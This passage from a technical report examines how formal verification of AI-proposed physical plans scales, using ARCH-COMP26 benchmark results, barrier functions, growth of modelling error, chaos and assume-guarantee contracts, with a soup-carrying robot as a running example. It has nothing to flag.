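| Temperature variables | Highest temperature at the centre |
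|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0297 |
| 8,000 | 0.0172 |
| 1 million | 0.0101 |
| 1 billion | 0.0088 |

If the safety limit were 0.02, 8,000 variables would have been enough to reach the same verdict as the full billion. The coarse versions happened to err on the safe side, but this wasn't guaranteed, because a coarser mesh approximates the heat equation without being a sound abstraction of it.

The billion-variable result depends on a very favourable structure. Only the starting temperature of the warm region was uncertain, and only the temperature at the centre mattered. Each point exchanges heat only with its neighbours, so nearly all the entries of A are zero. The method also checks the system only at separate moments, so it doesn't have to enlarge the sets to cover the time between, as other methods do. It uses ordinary rounded arithmetic because methods with guaranteed bounds could not handle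 models of this size, so its output is not a certificate that Dalrymple's small, trusted checker could accept.

Developers of such tools compare them each year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026), which covers the linear category, includes a version of the heated block with twice the time span. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, took 20 minutes to verify a model of it with 125,000 variables, including what happens between time steps. Neither CORA nor the other entrant, JuliaReach, solved the version with a million variables. The organisers also generated random models that the developers had not seen. CORA took 37 seconds on one with 100 variables and 27 seconds on one with 5,000, so for linear models the number of variables can be a poor guide to how long a check takes.

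### Adding detail only where the check fails

Counterexample-guided refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, begins with a very coarse model and adds detail only when a proof fails. In the soup example, the coarse model cannot distinguish calm soup from soup in mid-air. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The verifier checks the plan in the coarse model and finds a path to harm, in which soup leaves the pot halfway along the corridor and burns the person.
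2. It replays that path in a detailed model of the liquid. If the soup really would spill there, the plan is unsafe and the procedure stops.
3. If the detailed model shows that soup cannot spill at a steady speed, the path was an artefact of the coarse model. The verifier splits the coarse state responsible, for instance into "moving steadily" and "braking", and starts again.

The verifier might then need the detailed liquid model only for the last half-metre, where the robot brakes. A few rounds of splitting may be enough if the plan has a wide margin, but with a narrow margin the procedure may keep splitting until it has nearly rebuilt the full grid, and for continuous systems it may never finish. The procedure also needs the detailed model to test the paths against, so it cannot find a hazard missing from both models.

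### Proofs that skip the reachable set

A barrier function lets a verifier prove safety without calculating where the system goes. It assigns a number to every state so that the safe starting states and the harmful states lie on opposite sides of zero, and the system can never cross from one side to the other. Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a wall at distance s, and its brakes are on and achieve at least b. Let

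B = v² − 2bs.

The car starts with enough room to stop, so B is zero or negative. If it were touching the wall and still moving, s would be zero and B would equal v², which is positive. While the car brakes at an actual rate b′, the rate of change of B is −2v(b′ − b), which is never positive if b′ is at least b. B therefore cannot rise above zero, so the car cannot hit the wall. This short proof covers every starting speed and distance that leaves enough room to stop, and every braking rate of at least b, over any length of time.

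Finding B is the hard part. PRoTECT, a tool that first entered ARCH-COMP's nonlinear category in 2026, searches for it among polynomials. A degree-four polynomial in twelve variables has 1,820 coefficients, which is far more manageable than 10²⁴ cells. On a seven-variable model of enzyme reactions, PRoTECT found barriers in 4.4 seconds (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). These barriers hold for unlimited time, while the other tools covered at most 20 time units.

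PRoTECT succeeded on only two of the seven benchmarks. It cannot yet handle cosines, which appear in the equations for a turning car, or models that switch between modes. Barriers also cannot express some requirements, such as returning to normal operation after a fault. One of the two successes, on a pair of linked oscillators, holds only to within a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁷. If the search finds no barrier, the system may still be safe, because a higher-degree polynomial might have worked.

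A neural network can take shapes that a simple polynomial cannot. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained networks to serve as certificates of stability, a property related to safety. One program adjusts the network, while a δ-tolerant solver searches for states that violate the certificate's conditions and adds them to the training data. Training ends when the solver shows that no violations remain. That last search must cover every state in the region, so it can again take exponential time. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on systems with neural controllers (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural network verification is NP-complete, which means every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

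Polynomial barriers can work well with Dalrymple's small checker, because a successful search for one also produces an algebraic identity that a short program can confirm. Neural certificates are less suitable, since checking the network would still require a large search.

Proof length varies widely in results from KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Strauss and Mitsch used for the following-distance rule. One benchmark task was to bound the sum of the concentrations of three substances in a chemical reaction. KeYmaera X proved in 326 steps and 0.2 seconds that the sum never changes, whatever the reaction rates. It had no such shortcut for the linked oscillators and had to confirm an approximation of their motion. Checking only the first 0.1 seconds of a simplified version of the seven-second task took 54 million steps, so an efficient reachability calculation does not guarantee a short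 proof. That number will probably fall, since Geretti and colleagues describe the feature that confirms such approximations as an early preview.

### What tools can verify in 2026

Most physical systems are nonlinear, and for these the largest verified models are much smaller. Six tools entered the nonlinear category in 2026, one more than in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). The biggest benchmark is a standard model of a power grid with 14 connection points. It has 15 variables that change according to differential equations and 27 more that must satisfy algebraic equations at every moment. The task is to prove that the grid returns to normal within five seconds when one connection point loses power for 0.03 seconds. Only CORA succeeded, in about five minutes. Its developers used their knowledge of power systems to divide the grid into two parts for one stage of the calculation.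 Another tool, DynIbex, completed only half a second of the five-second period.

In a traffic benchmark, a car must follow a planned path without hitting anything, despite sensor errors and disturbances to its steering. The model has five variables for the car and five for the path. Three of the six tools verified the model, in 32 seconds, 152 seconds and just under ten minutes. That is too slow for decisions made while driving, but an operator could check a planned delivery route overnight.

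Systems with neural controllers are even smaller. Sasaki and colleagues report on twelve benchmarks with at most twelve state variables and controllers of no more than about a thousand neurons. In the hardest one that any tool verified in full, a small drone has to rise to a height of one metre and stay within six centimetres of it. In each direction, its starting position is uncertain by 0.4 metres and its starting velocity by 0.4 metres per second. CORA verified five seconds of flight in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, took almost an hour and had to divide the starting states into 1,024 boxes.

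JuliaReach could not verify the full task, but it succeeded in about ten seconds when the starting uncertainty was reduced from 0.4 to 0.004. Covering the original range with boxes that small would take 100 in each of six dimensions, or 10¹² runs. A tool needs a grid again whenever it has to split the starting states finely to keep its calculations accurate.

The benchmarks are the same ones that *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered a year earlier, and the verdicts have hardly changed. Some tools have become faster, though, and JuliaReach cut its time for one double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

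### Why some small models are expensive

In several of these benchmarks, the number of variables stays the same while one other feature changes. Each row below compares two versions that the same tool checked.

| Model and tool | Variables | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrating beam, JuliaReach | 2,000 | Uncertain but constant load: 4 s | Load that can vary at any moment: 869 s |
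| Enzyme reactions, DynIbex | 7 | Starting values known to within 0.01: 12 s | Known to within 0.1: 1,820 s |
| Chemical reaction, DynIbex | 3 | Fast and slow rates moderately far apart: 831 s | Very far apart: 6,432 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, CORA | 4 | Controller trained for robustness: 2 s | Controller with standard training: 412 s |

The load on the beam lies between 9,900 and 10,100 in both versions. When it can vary over time, the tool has to allow for every possible pattern of change, and JuliaReach needed time steps 900 times shorter to keep the result precise. CORA's run time less than doubled on the same problem, so a better algorithm can avoid part of the extra computing time.

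A wide range of starting states takes more computation to check because nonlinear equations bend the set of states, and wider sets bend more. The tool encloses the bent set in a simpler shape, which includes some states that the system cannot reach, and those extra states spread in the next step. For the enzyme reactions, DynIbex had to split the widest starting set into 64 parts. The extra states spread even faster if the system itself amplifies small differences.

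The chemical reaction combines very fast processes, which require the tool to take short steps, with very slow ones, which require it to take many. Another tool, Ariadne, took 10,000 steps on the easiest version and about 124,000 on the hardest.

A model that can switch between modes gives the checker more branches to follow. In a benchmark about a spacecraft approaching a space station, the crew may abort at any moment between minute 120 and minute 150, and each possible moment creates a separate branch. The tool Ariadne could not finish because it had no way to merge these branches. Three other tools finished in 37 to 141 seconds.

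Checking also takes more computation when a neural controller makes frequent decisions. In one benchmark with only four variables, a controller has to balance a pole on a cart. It acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and CORA must pass its approximations through the network each time. CORA verified the task only after its developers shrank each starting range to 40 percent of its original size.

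The specification can also make verification difficult. A spacecraft-docking benchmark has four variables and linear motion, yet no tool has verified the full version. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the target and involves square roots.

Developers can reduce the computation needed to check a model by simplifying one of these features, but this can change the verdict. Most tools model a single pendulum's controller as reading the state every 0.05 seconds and holding its command in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified this version. The tool immrax can only model a controller that responds continuously, and in that version the pendulum reaches the safe range too late. Neither version is a sound abstraction of the other, so a proof about one can't reliably be applied to the other.

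For the soup robot, these results suggest that a detailed liquid surface may take less computation to check than the person. Small waves in a pot obey nearly linear equations, so a model could include hundreds of variables for them. Modeling a person who can change direction at any moment takes only a few variables, but the person acts like the varying load on the beam, and a neural controller that reacts to the person adds repeated decisions. When soup slops over the rim, it switches to a different kind of motion, and the nearly linear equations no longer apply.

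## How do small modelling errors grow over a long plan?

The soup robot's plan lasted eight seconds, but a robot that carries meals for a whole shift relies on its world model for hours. Over that time, events that the model excludes are more likely to occur. Even if the model is nearly right at every step, small errors in the predicted state may build up until the prediction is useless. Better sensors and feedback help limit this build-up, but they help much less with events that the model excludes.

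### The chance of a wrong step

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the chance that the model fails during a plan. Suppose a verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan should then be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 99 percent confidence over 10,000 steps, ε can be at most about one in a million. The table below applies the formula to a robot whose model advances by a tenth of a second per step. The table's last column uses the cap of 1 in 10,000 from Dalrymple's example specification.

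| Length of plan | Steps | Largest ε for 99% confidence | Largest ε for 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 80 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 17 minutes | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 8 hours | 288,000 | 1 in 29 million | 1 in 2.9 billion |

To support an error rate of one in N steps by testing, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, an engineer needs about 3N steps without an error. That takes 83 hours of operation for one in a million, and 27 years for one in 2.9 billion. Both times assume that the steps are independent, which is optimistic because a robot rolling down an empty corridor repeats nearly the same step many times.

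The formula holds if the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier error, stays below ε, so errors need not be independent. If ε limits only the average chance at each step, adding these chances shows that the probability of no error is at least 1 − nε, which is also 99 percent in the 10,000-step case. When errors cluster, as when a model that omits the soup is wrong whenever the robot brakes, the formula underestimates the chance of an error-free plan. Estimating ε is hard because test runs with little braking would suggest a tiny value, and a planner that seeks out model errors would push the true value up.

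The formula also needs a clear definition of "wrong". A model that lists the possible next states is wrong when the real one is missing from the list. The definition is less clear for a model that gives probabilities. If it puts the chance of a slip at one in 100,000 when the true chance is one in 1,000, it is wrong at every step, even though slips remain rare.

### Errors that double

In an unstable system, an error in a predicted position grows even if no new errors are added. If the error starts at 1 millimetre and doubles every second, it reaches about a metre after ten seconds. A sensor a thousand times more accurate would reduce the starting error to a micrometre, but the error would still reach about a metre after twenty seconds, only ten seconds later.

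The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this growth. It is the average rate at which two almost identical courses of events separate, so a small starting error e₀ becomes roughly e₀e^(λt) after time t. Doubling every second corresponds to λ = 0.69 per second, and a negative exponent means that errors shrink. If a plan can tolerate an error of E, the prediction remains good enough for about

T = (1/λ) ln(E/e₀).

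Measuring the starting state more precisely keeps a prediction accurate for only a little longer, because that time grows with the logarithm of the precision. A system is chaotic if its Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow exponentially, is positive and its motion stays within limits, like that of a ball bouncing around a table.

A perfect measurement of the starting state would not solve the problem either, because errors in the model's equations keep creating new differences, which then grow. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, give a bound that includes both sources:

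e(t) ≤ e₀e^(Lt) + (d/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

Here L limits how quickly nearby states can separate, and d is the largest error in the model's rates of change. If the initial state is known exactly, d is 1 millimetre per second and L is 0.69, the bound reaches 1.5 metres after ten seconds.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how errors grow on an idealised table with three round bumpers. If the ball's path shifts sideways by a small distance s, it hits a bumper of radius R at a point where the angle of the surface differs by at least s/R, which changes the rebound direction by at least 2s/R. After the ball travels a distance L to the next bumper, the shifted path is at least 2L/R times s away from the original. If R is 2 centimetres and L is 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. At that rate, an error the size of an atom reaches 2.4 centimetres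 after 12 bounces, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next bumper.

It can be hard to tell whether a bad prediction comes from the measurements or the model. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took 732 past forecasts by the weather model GraphCast and adjusted their starting conditions to match what the weather later did. The ten-day error fell by 86 percent on average, but the method required knowing the later weather, so it doesn't yet help real forecasters. When they gave the same starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, which suggests that many of the adjustments had compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then adjusted GraphCast itself instead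 of its starting conditions and got a similar improvement. An engineer therefore can't tell from drifting predictions alone whether to buy better sensors or correct the equations.

Assuming a constant doubling time is also optimistic. In the atmosphere, which combines large slow motions with small fast ones, the smallest errors grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models mostly lack this effect. They reproduced this in a standard test system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at coarse time steps, had a Lyapunov exponent about eight times too small, yet it predicted those variables with roughly a seventh of the error of a network trained on everything. A developer who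 compared the two networks by accuracy would choose the one that understates error growth, and a verifier that relied on it could calculate a reachable set much smaller than the real one.

### Swelling caused by the calculation

Reachable sets also grow, as they did for the enzyme reactions, because the verifier encloses them in a simpler shape, often a box with one range for each variable. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) illustrates this wrapping effect with an ideal pendulum. If position is plotted against speed in suitable units, the pendulum's states rotate. A square set of states keeps its size as it turns, but after an eighth of a turn it stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. If the verifier continues from this box, each further eighth of a turn widens the box by the same factor. After one full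 swing the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the true set is back where it started.

The wrapping effect can make a stable system look unstable. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) describes a filter that takes 1.8 times its last value, subtracts 0.9 times the value before that and adds an input. Its output settles near 14, but when it is calculated with interval arithmetic, which uses ranges instead of single numbers, the range grows from 0.1 wide to about 10³³ wide in 100 steps. The filter's last two values are closely related, so much of their uncertainty cancels in the subtraction. Interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated and adds their widths, so the range more than doubles at each step.

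Because the swollen set still contains every state that the model allows, wrapping makes the check overly cautious but does not make it miss hazards. Lohner's method, which Revol tests, can reduce wrapping by turning the box along with the set. Combining several steps into one calculation before drawing a new box can also help. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) splits the uncertain region into smaller boxes, each of which swells less.

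A long horizon can still require a lot of computation. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) reduces wrapping by following only the boundary of the set. In one of its examples, horizons of up to 2 time units took less than 0.31 seconds to compute, while a horizon of 4 took about 20 seconds and needed more than five times as many starting boxes.

### Correcting errors along the way

So far nobody has corrected the errors as they arose. Suppose instead that the robot measures its distance from the planned line and steers back. If each step halves the existing error and adds at most w of new error, then

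eₖ₊₁ ≤ ½eₖ + w.

If a robot starts on the line, and each step halves its existing error and adds at most w of new error, it can be off by at most w after one step, 1.5w after two and 1.75w after three. Its error always stays below 2w. More generally, if each step leaves a fraction α of the old error, the error stays below w/(1 − α).

If an uneven floor can push the soup robot sideways by a centimetre every tenth of a second, a robot that never corrects its course could drift 80 centimetres in eight seconds. A robot that halves its error every tenth of a second stays within 2 centimetres of its course. So the corridor example's 10-centimetre allowance for steering is realistic only for a robot that corrects its course.

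Tsukamoto and colleagues prove the same for a wide class of systems in which feedback makes nearby trajectories converge. In the simplest case, the error settles at no more than d/α, where α is now the rate of convergence. The model error of 1 millimetre per second that could produce an error of 1.5 metres in ten seconds now produces at most 1.4 millimetres, however long the plan lasts. If the model's error increases with distance from the planned path, it must do so more slowly than the feedback removes the deviation, or the guarantee fails.

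A verifier can sometimes certify a policy, a rule that picks each action from the latest measurements, when it cannot certify a fixed sequence of actions for the same task. For a fixed sequence, it has to allow for disturbances that all push the same way and are never corrected. The resulting sets of possible states "can quickly grow unreasonably large", according to *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019). That paper adds a correction to each action in proportion to the deviation, which pulls the possible states back towards the centre of each set. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise calls predictions for fixed sequences unrealistically conservative, because they ignore the feedback that will counteract the noise.

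With a policy, the proof might not depend on the plan's length. The verifier defines a tube around the planned path and shows that, from any state in the tube, the policy's next action keeps the system inside it under any disturbance the model allows. By induction, the system stays in the tube at every later step, as in the proof for the following-distance rule.

The James Webb Space Telescope relies on feedback of this kind. It circles L2, a point where the balance of gravity is unstable, so small errors in its path grow. Its operators schedule thruster firings every 42 days on average and skip any that would make a negligible difference, according to *JWST Orbit*, a guide from STScI, the institute that operates the telescope. Their predictions only have to be precise enough to last until the next correction.

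Feedback does much less to reduce the chance of a wrong step. The tube proof fails if a disturbance exceeds w, which has more time to happen in a longer plan. A policy may recover from a disturbance moderately larger than w if there is safe space outside the tube, but the probability of safety that the proof can guarantee is still at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.

### Hazards that feedback cannot correct

A robot can steer back after drifting, but it cannot return spilled soup to the pot or released gas to a cylinder. Before an irreversible action, the model has to be right about everything harmful that could follow. The Webb telescope also has a point of no return. Randy Kimble, a NASA project scientist, compared the telescope to a rock that Sisyphus rolls up a gentle hill and must never let roll over the top. Each thruster firing deliberately stops a little short of that point, which leaves a safety margin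 against an overshoot the mission could not correct.

Errors that build up slowly can make feedback fail by corrupting the measurements it depends on. On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, attributes the failure to a tracking calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* reports that the clock error was 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. A Scud travelling at about 1.7 kilometres per second covers nearly 600 metres in 0.3433 seconds.

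This error grew linearly, without chaos. According to GAO, the designers had expected a battery to run for only a few hours at one site, and this one had run for more than 100. Radar tracking is a form of feedback, but the faulty calculation made the system look for the missile in the wrong place, so it never got the measurement that could have corrected the error. GAO found that Israeli data had shown a loss of accuracy after eight hours of running, and that the army had modified the software in response, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

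### Does chaos make guarantees impossible?

Some critics argue that chaos makes a sufficiently accurate world model impossible even in principle. On more practical grounds, *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* predicts that nobody will have good enough data about starting conditions for most serious AI threats, and that guarantees will at best cover rough approximations "over short periods of time". Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the verifier can account for it. The proof then claims no more than the model supports, but it may not be useful. In a chaotic system, the reachable set soon spreads over most of the system's possible states, and the verifier has to reject any plan whose safety depends on which state the system is in.

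Many plans don't depend on predicting an exact path. A verifier could prove that a pinball stays under the glass without predicting its path, though it could not certify that the ball will hit a particular bumper after 12 bounces. Heninger observes that skilled players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that bring it back, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that control can sometimes remove the chaos, as when rapid vibration holds a double pendulum upright. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* stresses the limits that chaos sets but grants that people can reliably predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems. Those statistics may be enough to check a specification that caps the probability of harm.

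A verifier could certify a crane on a building site even though nobody can forecast the wind there three weeks ahead, provided the crane lifts only in light wind and sets its load down when the wind rises. The model would still have to bound how much the wind can strengthen in the few minutes the crane needs to lower the load.

Releasing a toxic gas on the same site is different, because nobody can recover the gas. The verifier could approve the release if the total amount were too small to hurt anyone wherever it drifted. If the gas lingered for weeks and could harm people in some places, the plan's safety would depend on weather that nobody can predict, and the verifier would have to reject the plan.

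## What happens to the required precision when a plan touches more domains?

Whether a released gas hurts anyone depends on its chemistry, the wind and the lungs of the people who breathe it. Each of these belongs to a different domain, a kind of phenomenon with its own models, and a plan that touches several domains needs a world model that connects them. Ten connected models are much harder to build and check than ten separate ones, because the modeller has to describe more interactions, the verifier has to check more combinations of states, and each part of the model has to be wrong less often.

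### Combinations, pairs and a shared error budget

Suppose each domain has n variables and each variable can take r values, so that a model of one domain has rⁿ states. Any state of one domain can occur together with any state of another, so k domains have

(rⁿ)ᵏ = r^(kn)

joint states. With three variables of 100 values each, one domain has a million states and ten domains have 10⁶⁰. If the verifier could check the ten domains separately, it would have only ten million states to look at.

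Some linear models, such as the heated block with a billion temperatures, are easier to verify than their state counts suggest. But a model of a robot at work has to include smooth motion, software that switches between modes, and people who may do any of several things, and few shortcuts work on models that combine all three.

The number of possible interactions also grows. Among k domains there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ten domains have 45. Many pairs hardly affect each other, but leaving one out of the model assumes that its interactions don't matter, and that assumption needs justification. Some hazards involve three domains at once, and ten domains contain 120 triples. For example, a gas leak may be harmless until a relay sparks while the ventilation software has the fan switched off.

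Dalrymple's example specification caps the probability of harm at 10⁻⁴. Suppose that the proof can fail whenever the model of any domain, or of any interface between two domains, is wrong in a way that matters. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are independent. Ten domains and 45 interfaces make 55 parts, so with equal shares each part may be wrong with a probability of only

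10⁻⁴ / 55 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

| Domains | Joint states | Pairs | Permitted chance of error for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 10¹² | 1 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 5 | 10³⁰ | 10 | 1 in 150,000 |
| 10 | 10⁶⁰ | 45 | 1 in 550,000 |
| 20 | 10¹²⁰ | 190 | 1 in 2.1 million |

To support a figure of one in 550,000 by testing, an engineer would need about 1.65 million error-free trials for each of the 55 parts. Each part's share of the allowed error also has to cover the whole plan. If the plan has 80 steps, like the soup robot's eight seconds in the corridor, each part's chance of being wrong at any one step can be at most about one in 44 million. For an eight-hour shift, that limit is one in 158 billion.

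The shares don't have to be equal. If 54 of the parts each have an error probability of 10⁻⁸, they use up about half a percent of the budget and leave the rest for the last part. This helps when one domain is hard to model, but not enough if that domain's model is wrong once in a thousand cases, because the sum is then above 10⁻³ however good the other models are. Improving the model of the motor therefore does little good when most of the uncertainty comes from the people around it.

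### A few watts of waste heat

A quantity that hardly matters in one domain can decide whether a plan is safe in another. Suppose the soup robot's motor draws 100 watts and turns 10 of them into heat. An engineer can ignore that heat when predicting where the robot will go, because the controller measures the robot's speed and holds it steady. But the motor sits in a closed compartment next to the battery. After an hour of deliveries, the compartment is 2 degrees warmer than the corridor for every watt of heat, or 20 degrees warmer in total. The corridor outside a busy kitchen may be at 35 degrees, so the battery reaches 55, and the plan passes if the battery's limit is 60.

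Now suppose the motor actually gives off 15 watts. The robot moves exactly as before, but the battery reaches 65 degrees and the protection software cuts the power. The wheels lock halfway along the corridor and the soup spills over the rim. The error in the thermal model has led to a burn through its effects on the battery, the software and the mechanics.

The battery had 5 degrees to spare and warms by 2 degrees per watt, so the model has to predict the heat to within 2.5 watts. In general, let mⱼ be the safety margin in domain j, and let sⱼ be how far an error of one unit in a shared quantity moves the result there. If that error is the only one, the model must know the quantity to within

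the smallest value of mⱼ / sⱼ over all the domains it affects.

Adding a domain can lower this smallest value but never raise it. The mechanical model could have tolerated an error of many watts, so nobody working on it alone would have had a reason to measure the heat more precisely.

### Contracts between models

Engineers can avoid checking all the domains together by giving each component an assume-guarantee contract, which lists assumptions about the component's surroundings and what the component guarantees when those assumptions hold. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) trace the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. They explain that a component that interacts with others is very unlikely to be safe in every possible environment, so a proof about it has to assume some conditions.

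In the simplest setting, a component has a state s, receives an input i, moves to a new state s′ and shows an output o to the others. Write φ for "this state is safe", α for the assumption about inputs and γ for the guarantee about outputs. The component satisfies its contract if

φ(s) and α(i) together imply φ(s′), and φ(s) implies γ(o).

A component in a safe state stays safe as long as its inputs are acceptable, and its outputs are acceptable while it is safe. Each component's assumptions must also follow from the other components' guarantees and from what the modeller assumes about the outside world, and the guarantees together must imply the specification for the whole system.

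For the robot, the motor's contract might assume a supply of 22 to 26 volts and a compartment below 60 degrees, and guarantee at most 12 watts of heat. The battery's contract might assume at most 12 watts of heat and a corridor no warmer than 35 degrees, and guarantee a temperature below 60 degrees and a supply of 22 to 26 volts. The worst case for the battery is 35 + 2 × 12 = 59 degrees, which is under the 60-degree limit. The two contracts are therefore compatible, and the motor's engineers don't need a model of the battery's chemistry.

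Checking each domain separately can take far less computation than checking a joint model. Suppose each of ten domains has three internal variables and receives two more from the others, and each variable can take 100 values. The verifier checks 100⁵ combinations per domain, or 10¹¹ in total. At a billion a second, that takes under two minutes, plus the time to compare the contracts, while the joint model has 10⁶⁰ states. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, describe a similar reduction in the search for proofs. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, so two searches of size 2ⁿ involve far fewer candidates than one of size 2²ⁿ. With n at 20, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion, provided somebody knows where to split the proof.

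*Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System* (2023) applies contracts to a model of a power grid with 39 connection points, where each subsystem gets its own controller and the guarantees combine into one for the whole grid. The largest grid in the 2026 tool competition had 14. According to the paper, a false assumption removes every guarantee that relied on it but leaves the others in place. If the robot's battery ages until it supplies only 20 volts, the motor's heat guarantee lapses, and the battery's temperature guarantee lapses with it.

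Contracts also make the check more conservative. The motor may give off 12 watts only on a steep ramp, and the only ramp may be in a cool part of the building. The contracts don't record that connection, so the verifier combines the motor's highest heat output with the hottest corridor. Each interface can add another such worst case, and over many interfaces these may use up the safety margin, so the check fails even though the real system is safe.

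### Where contracts fail

Contracts work badly when components affect each other strongly. Capucci and Myers study this for Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles down after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function gives every state a number, rather like an energy, which is zero at rest and shrinks when nothing disturbs the system. In a simple case with two components, the numbers V₁ and V₂ might obey

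dV₁/dt ≤ −V₁ + gV₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ −V₂ + gV₁,

where g measures how strongly each component disturbs the other. Adding the two lines gives, for the total V,

dV/dt ≤ −(1 − g)V.

If g is 0.5, the total still shrinks, but half as fast. If g is 1 or more, this proof fails, even though each component's own certificate is correct. Capucci and Myers track how much of the shrinking each connection uses up, and their rule extends stability to the combined system only if "enough slack" remains.

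By the same sum, if k components all disturb each other with strength g, the factor becomes 1 − (k − 1)g. With two components, g can be anything below 1, but with ten it must be below 1/9. An engineer who has shown only that g is below 1/2 can certify three such components but not four. If each component disturbs only two neighbours, however, the factor is 1 − 2g for any number of components. A plan that touches many domains is therefore much easier to certify if most pairs of domains don't disturb each other.

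Circular assumptions cause a different problem. The motor's contract relies on the battery's, and the battery's on the motor's. In a model that advances in steps, this is harmless as long as each output depends only on the component's present state. Both components start safe, so both guarantees hold. The guarantees make both assumptions true, which keeps both components safe at the next step, and the argument repeats. In continuous time there is no next step, and *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that safety of the whole cannot be deduced directly from the local guarantees. For an example, take two quantities that start at zero and obey

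dx/dt = √y and dy/dt = √x.

Each of x and y satisfies a contract under which it stays at zero as long as the other does. But x = y = t²/4 also solves both equations, and in that solution x and y leave zero at the same moment.

*Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) shows that ordinary contracts are enough for a cascade, where influence runs in one direction, but generally not for a feedback loop. A feedback loop can be handled with a stronger contract, in which each guarantee holds for some short time δ longer than its assumption. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses this kind of reasoning to extend a guarantee from one interval of length δ to the next. According to *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022), a component meets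 the stronger requirement if it stays safe under small disturbances and its rates of change never vary infinitely steeply, as √y does at zero. The stronger contract is realistic for heat passing from the motor to the battery, because the heat takes time to travel. It is harder to justify where two models exchange values instantly, as many circuit models do with voltage and current.

Models at different scales can satisfy a contract even when the same number means different things in each. A thermal engineer may average heat output over a minute because the compartment warms slowly. If the motor jams and gives off 300 watts for two seconds, the average over that minute is 10 watts, which is within the contract. The battery barely warms, but a thin wire inside the motor may already have melted. The contract has to state the time scale, and somebody has to know which time scales matter to the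 component on the other side.

Dalrymple and colleagues observe that many AI components lack a formal specification, so verifiers need ways to split up a system without being told what each part should do. They point to techniques that infer the interfaces automatically. It is hard to see how these techniques would determine what a camera network guarantees when it reports that a corridor is empty, since no formula defines what an empty corridor looks like.

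The check on the wiring also covers only the connections that someone has listed. An engineer who lists voltage, current and torque as the motor's connections will get a valid proof that ignores the heat the motor gives off. Contracts reduce the work of checking 45 interfaces, but people still have to find out what passes through each one.

### A common language for models

Contracts between domains are hard to write when the models use different kinds of mathematics. A battery model may consist of differential equations, a controller may be a table of discrete states, and a wireless link may be a Markov process. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is trying to build a common foundation for writing and connecting all of these. Ammann describes it as a "common substrate" for systems that mix discrete control with continuous dynamics, deterministic programs with random processes, and conventional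 components with neural ones. Using a single existing language would limit the programme's applications, so the substrate is meant to host many languages and to represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty.

The programme is relying on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things of any kind combine. Circuits, program structures and hybrid automata can all be drawn as diagrams of connected objects, and the programme hopes that one theory of diagrams will support compositional reasoning about all of them. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis for the database language SQL and most business software. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and has redirected to this and its other tools £18 million that it had planned to spend on fine-tuning AI models.

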